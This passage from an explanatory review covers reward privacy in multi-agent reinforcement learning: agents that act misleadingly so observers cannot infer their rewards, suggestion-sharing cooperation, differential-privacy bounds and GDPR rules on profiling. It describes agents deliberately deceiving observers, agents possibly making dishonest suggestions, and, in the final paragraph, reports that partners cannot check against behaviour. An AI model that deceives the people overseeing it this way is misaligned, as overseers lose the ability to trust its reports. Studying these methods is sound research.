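| Computer network defence | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Misleading behaviour hid the agent's rewards much better than random behaviour in all the environments except the last, although Chirra and colleagues write that it did better in every one. Random behaviour also failed to hide the rewards when the observer saw only ten episodes. In three environments, a policy planned with the inferred rewards did almost as well as the best possible policy, even when the agent had accepted a low return to protect its privacy. With misleading behaviour, the agent gets more privacy as it gives up more return.

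The advantage over noisy training is less clear. Adding noise to the value function during training produced correlations of 0.31, 0.09 and 0.11 in three environments, compared with 0.30, 0.03 and 0.05 for misleading agents. With another type of anti-reward, misleading agents revealed more than noisy ones. Chirra and colleagues argue that the main benefit is control, because their agent can choose its minimum return in advance, while the return under noisy training varies unpredictably. But the comparison omits both methods' returns, so it can't show which hides more for the same loss.

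It is also unclear how long the deception would last. Chirra and colleagues tested two observers that knew about it. Both grouped the places the agent visited into clusters and inferred the rewards from only one cluster, and neither did better than an unsuspecting observer. The experiments don't include a more capable adversary, which could search for reward functions that would lead this particular algorithm to behave as it did. The misleading policies are also deterministic by default, so poachers who were wrong about what the rangers value could still predict where the rangers would be. The agent can switch between several misleading policies to become less predictable.

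### Exchanging suggestions instead of rewards

Agents that want to cooperate may be able to do so without disclosing rewards or having others infer them. Jin, Wei and Montana (2024), in *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, let each agent tell the others how it would like them to act. Agent i learns its own policy πᵢᵢ and a suggested policy πᵢⱼ for every other agent j. It chooses both to increase its own return, but pays a penalty proportional to

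‖πᵢⱼ − πⱼⱼ‖² + ‖πᵢᵢ − πⱼᵢ‖²

The first term keeps its suggestion close to what j actually does. The second keeps its own policy close to what j suggests, which is how j's interests affect its behaviour. (The algorithm applies each term only where an update would otherwise widen the gap.)

One test game works like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two predators can approach their prey or stay away. If both approach, each gets −1, and if neither does, each gets −3. If only one approaches, it gets −4 and the other gets 0. An agent always gets 1 more by staying away than by approaching, but it gets 3 more if the other approaches. Each therefore suggests that the other approach, and the penalty for ignoring this suggestion can outweigh the gain from staying away. Jin and colleagues' agents learned to approach together almost every time.

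Jin and colleagues also tested the method in a navigation task, an eight-agent version of the predator game, and small versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Over five runs per game, it did about as well as or better than methods that share value estimates or policy parameters. Performance dropped sharply when they removed the penalties, so the agents' own interests were not enough to produce these results.

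The method keeps rewards private, but it reveals more than its description suggests. Jin and colleagues write that agents exchange "only action suggestions", yet their algorithm also has each agent send its neighbours its own action probabilities for every state in the episode. An observer would normally need many observations to estimate these probabilities, but here the neighbours receive them exactly. In their household electricity example, Jin and colleagues point out that a consumer's usage policy can reveal their daily routine and financial constraints. Under their algorithm, households would share that policy for the situations they encountered.

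The suggestions also reveal that an agent benefits when the other agent cooperates, which its own choices in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma can't show. The other agent could use this information to help or to make threats. But the suggestions don't reveal how large the benefit is, because the penalty also pulls them towards what the other agent already does.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal privacy guarantee and that it assumes agents make honest suggestions. An agent with a different owner could ask for more cooperation than it would give in return. Adding differential privacy might limit what the exchange reveals, but it would probably make coordination less exact. *Differentially Private Equilibrium Finding in Polymatrix Games* (2025) proves a lower bound of this kind for algorithms in which players look for an equilibrium by exchanging information.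 In some specially constructed games, a private algorithm must leave players with something to gain by switching strategies. The bound on this error is

(1 − δ) / (28(1 + e^ε))

which is about 0.01 for ε = 1 and δ = 0. It is small, but it doesn't vanish at any finite budget.

### When the observed agents are people

Households and drivers have legal rights that artificial agents don't. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example by analysing or predicting their economic situation, personal preferences, behaviour, location or movements.

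Inferring an identifiable person's reward function from their actions fits this definition closely. The definition includes predictions, so it covers preferences the person never stated. A car that estimates how altruistic another driver is may be profiling that driver if it also records their number plate. The regulation would not apply if nobody could link the data to a person.

The GDPR generally allows profiling, but whoever is responsible for it needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override, and must normally tell the person about the processing. Under Article 21, people can object to profiling based on legitimate interests, and it must then stop unless there are compelling grounds to continue. Profiling for direct marketing must always stop if the person objects.

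Article 22 is stricter about decisions that rely solely on automated processing, including profiling, and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. They are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and they require safeguards. Refusing someone credit could count as such a decision, but a car's decision to merge rarely would. The seller in the earlier example may still charge the higher price, but EU consumer law requires online traders to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price.

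### Readable to partners, readable to adversaries

Methods that infer an agent's rewards work best when its behaviour is informative, and defences against inference work by making behaviour less informative. If partners and adversaries see the same actions, an agent can't easily reveal its rewards to its partners while hiding them from its adversaries.

If the behaviour of the buyer who values the product at 10 reveals this valuation, a seller can take 4 from them. But the partner with a free unit will give it to them for certain instead of tossing a coin, which is worth an extra 5 on average. If the buyer can't tell who is watching, revealing the valuation benefits them on average only if more than four in nine observers are such partners.

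*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies two agents with completely opposed interests. One agent knows the true objective and may try to mask it, while the other tries to infer it and act on it. The better-informed agent has to weigh each action's immediate reward against what the action reveals about the objective.

Between the extremes, the value of privacy depends on how far the agents' interests agree. *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) compares each agent's long-run costs with and without privacy noise, in games where the state changes linearly and costs are quadratic. The noise makes agents worse off when their objectives are sufficiently aligned, but it can make an agent better off when the objectives conflict strongly enough.

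An agent could try to mislead everyone who watches it and tell only trusted partners its true rewards. Those partners would then depend on the reward access that inference from behaviour was supposed to replace. They would also struggle to check the agent's reports against its behaviour, because the agent chose that behaviour to mislead.
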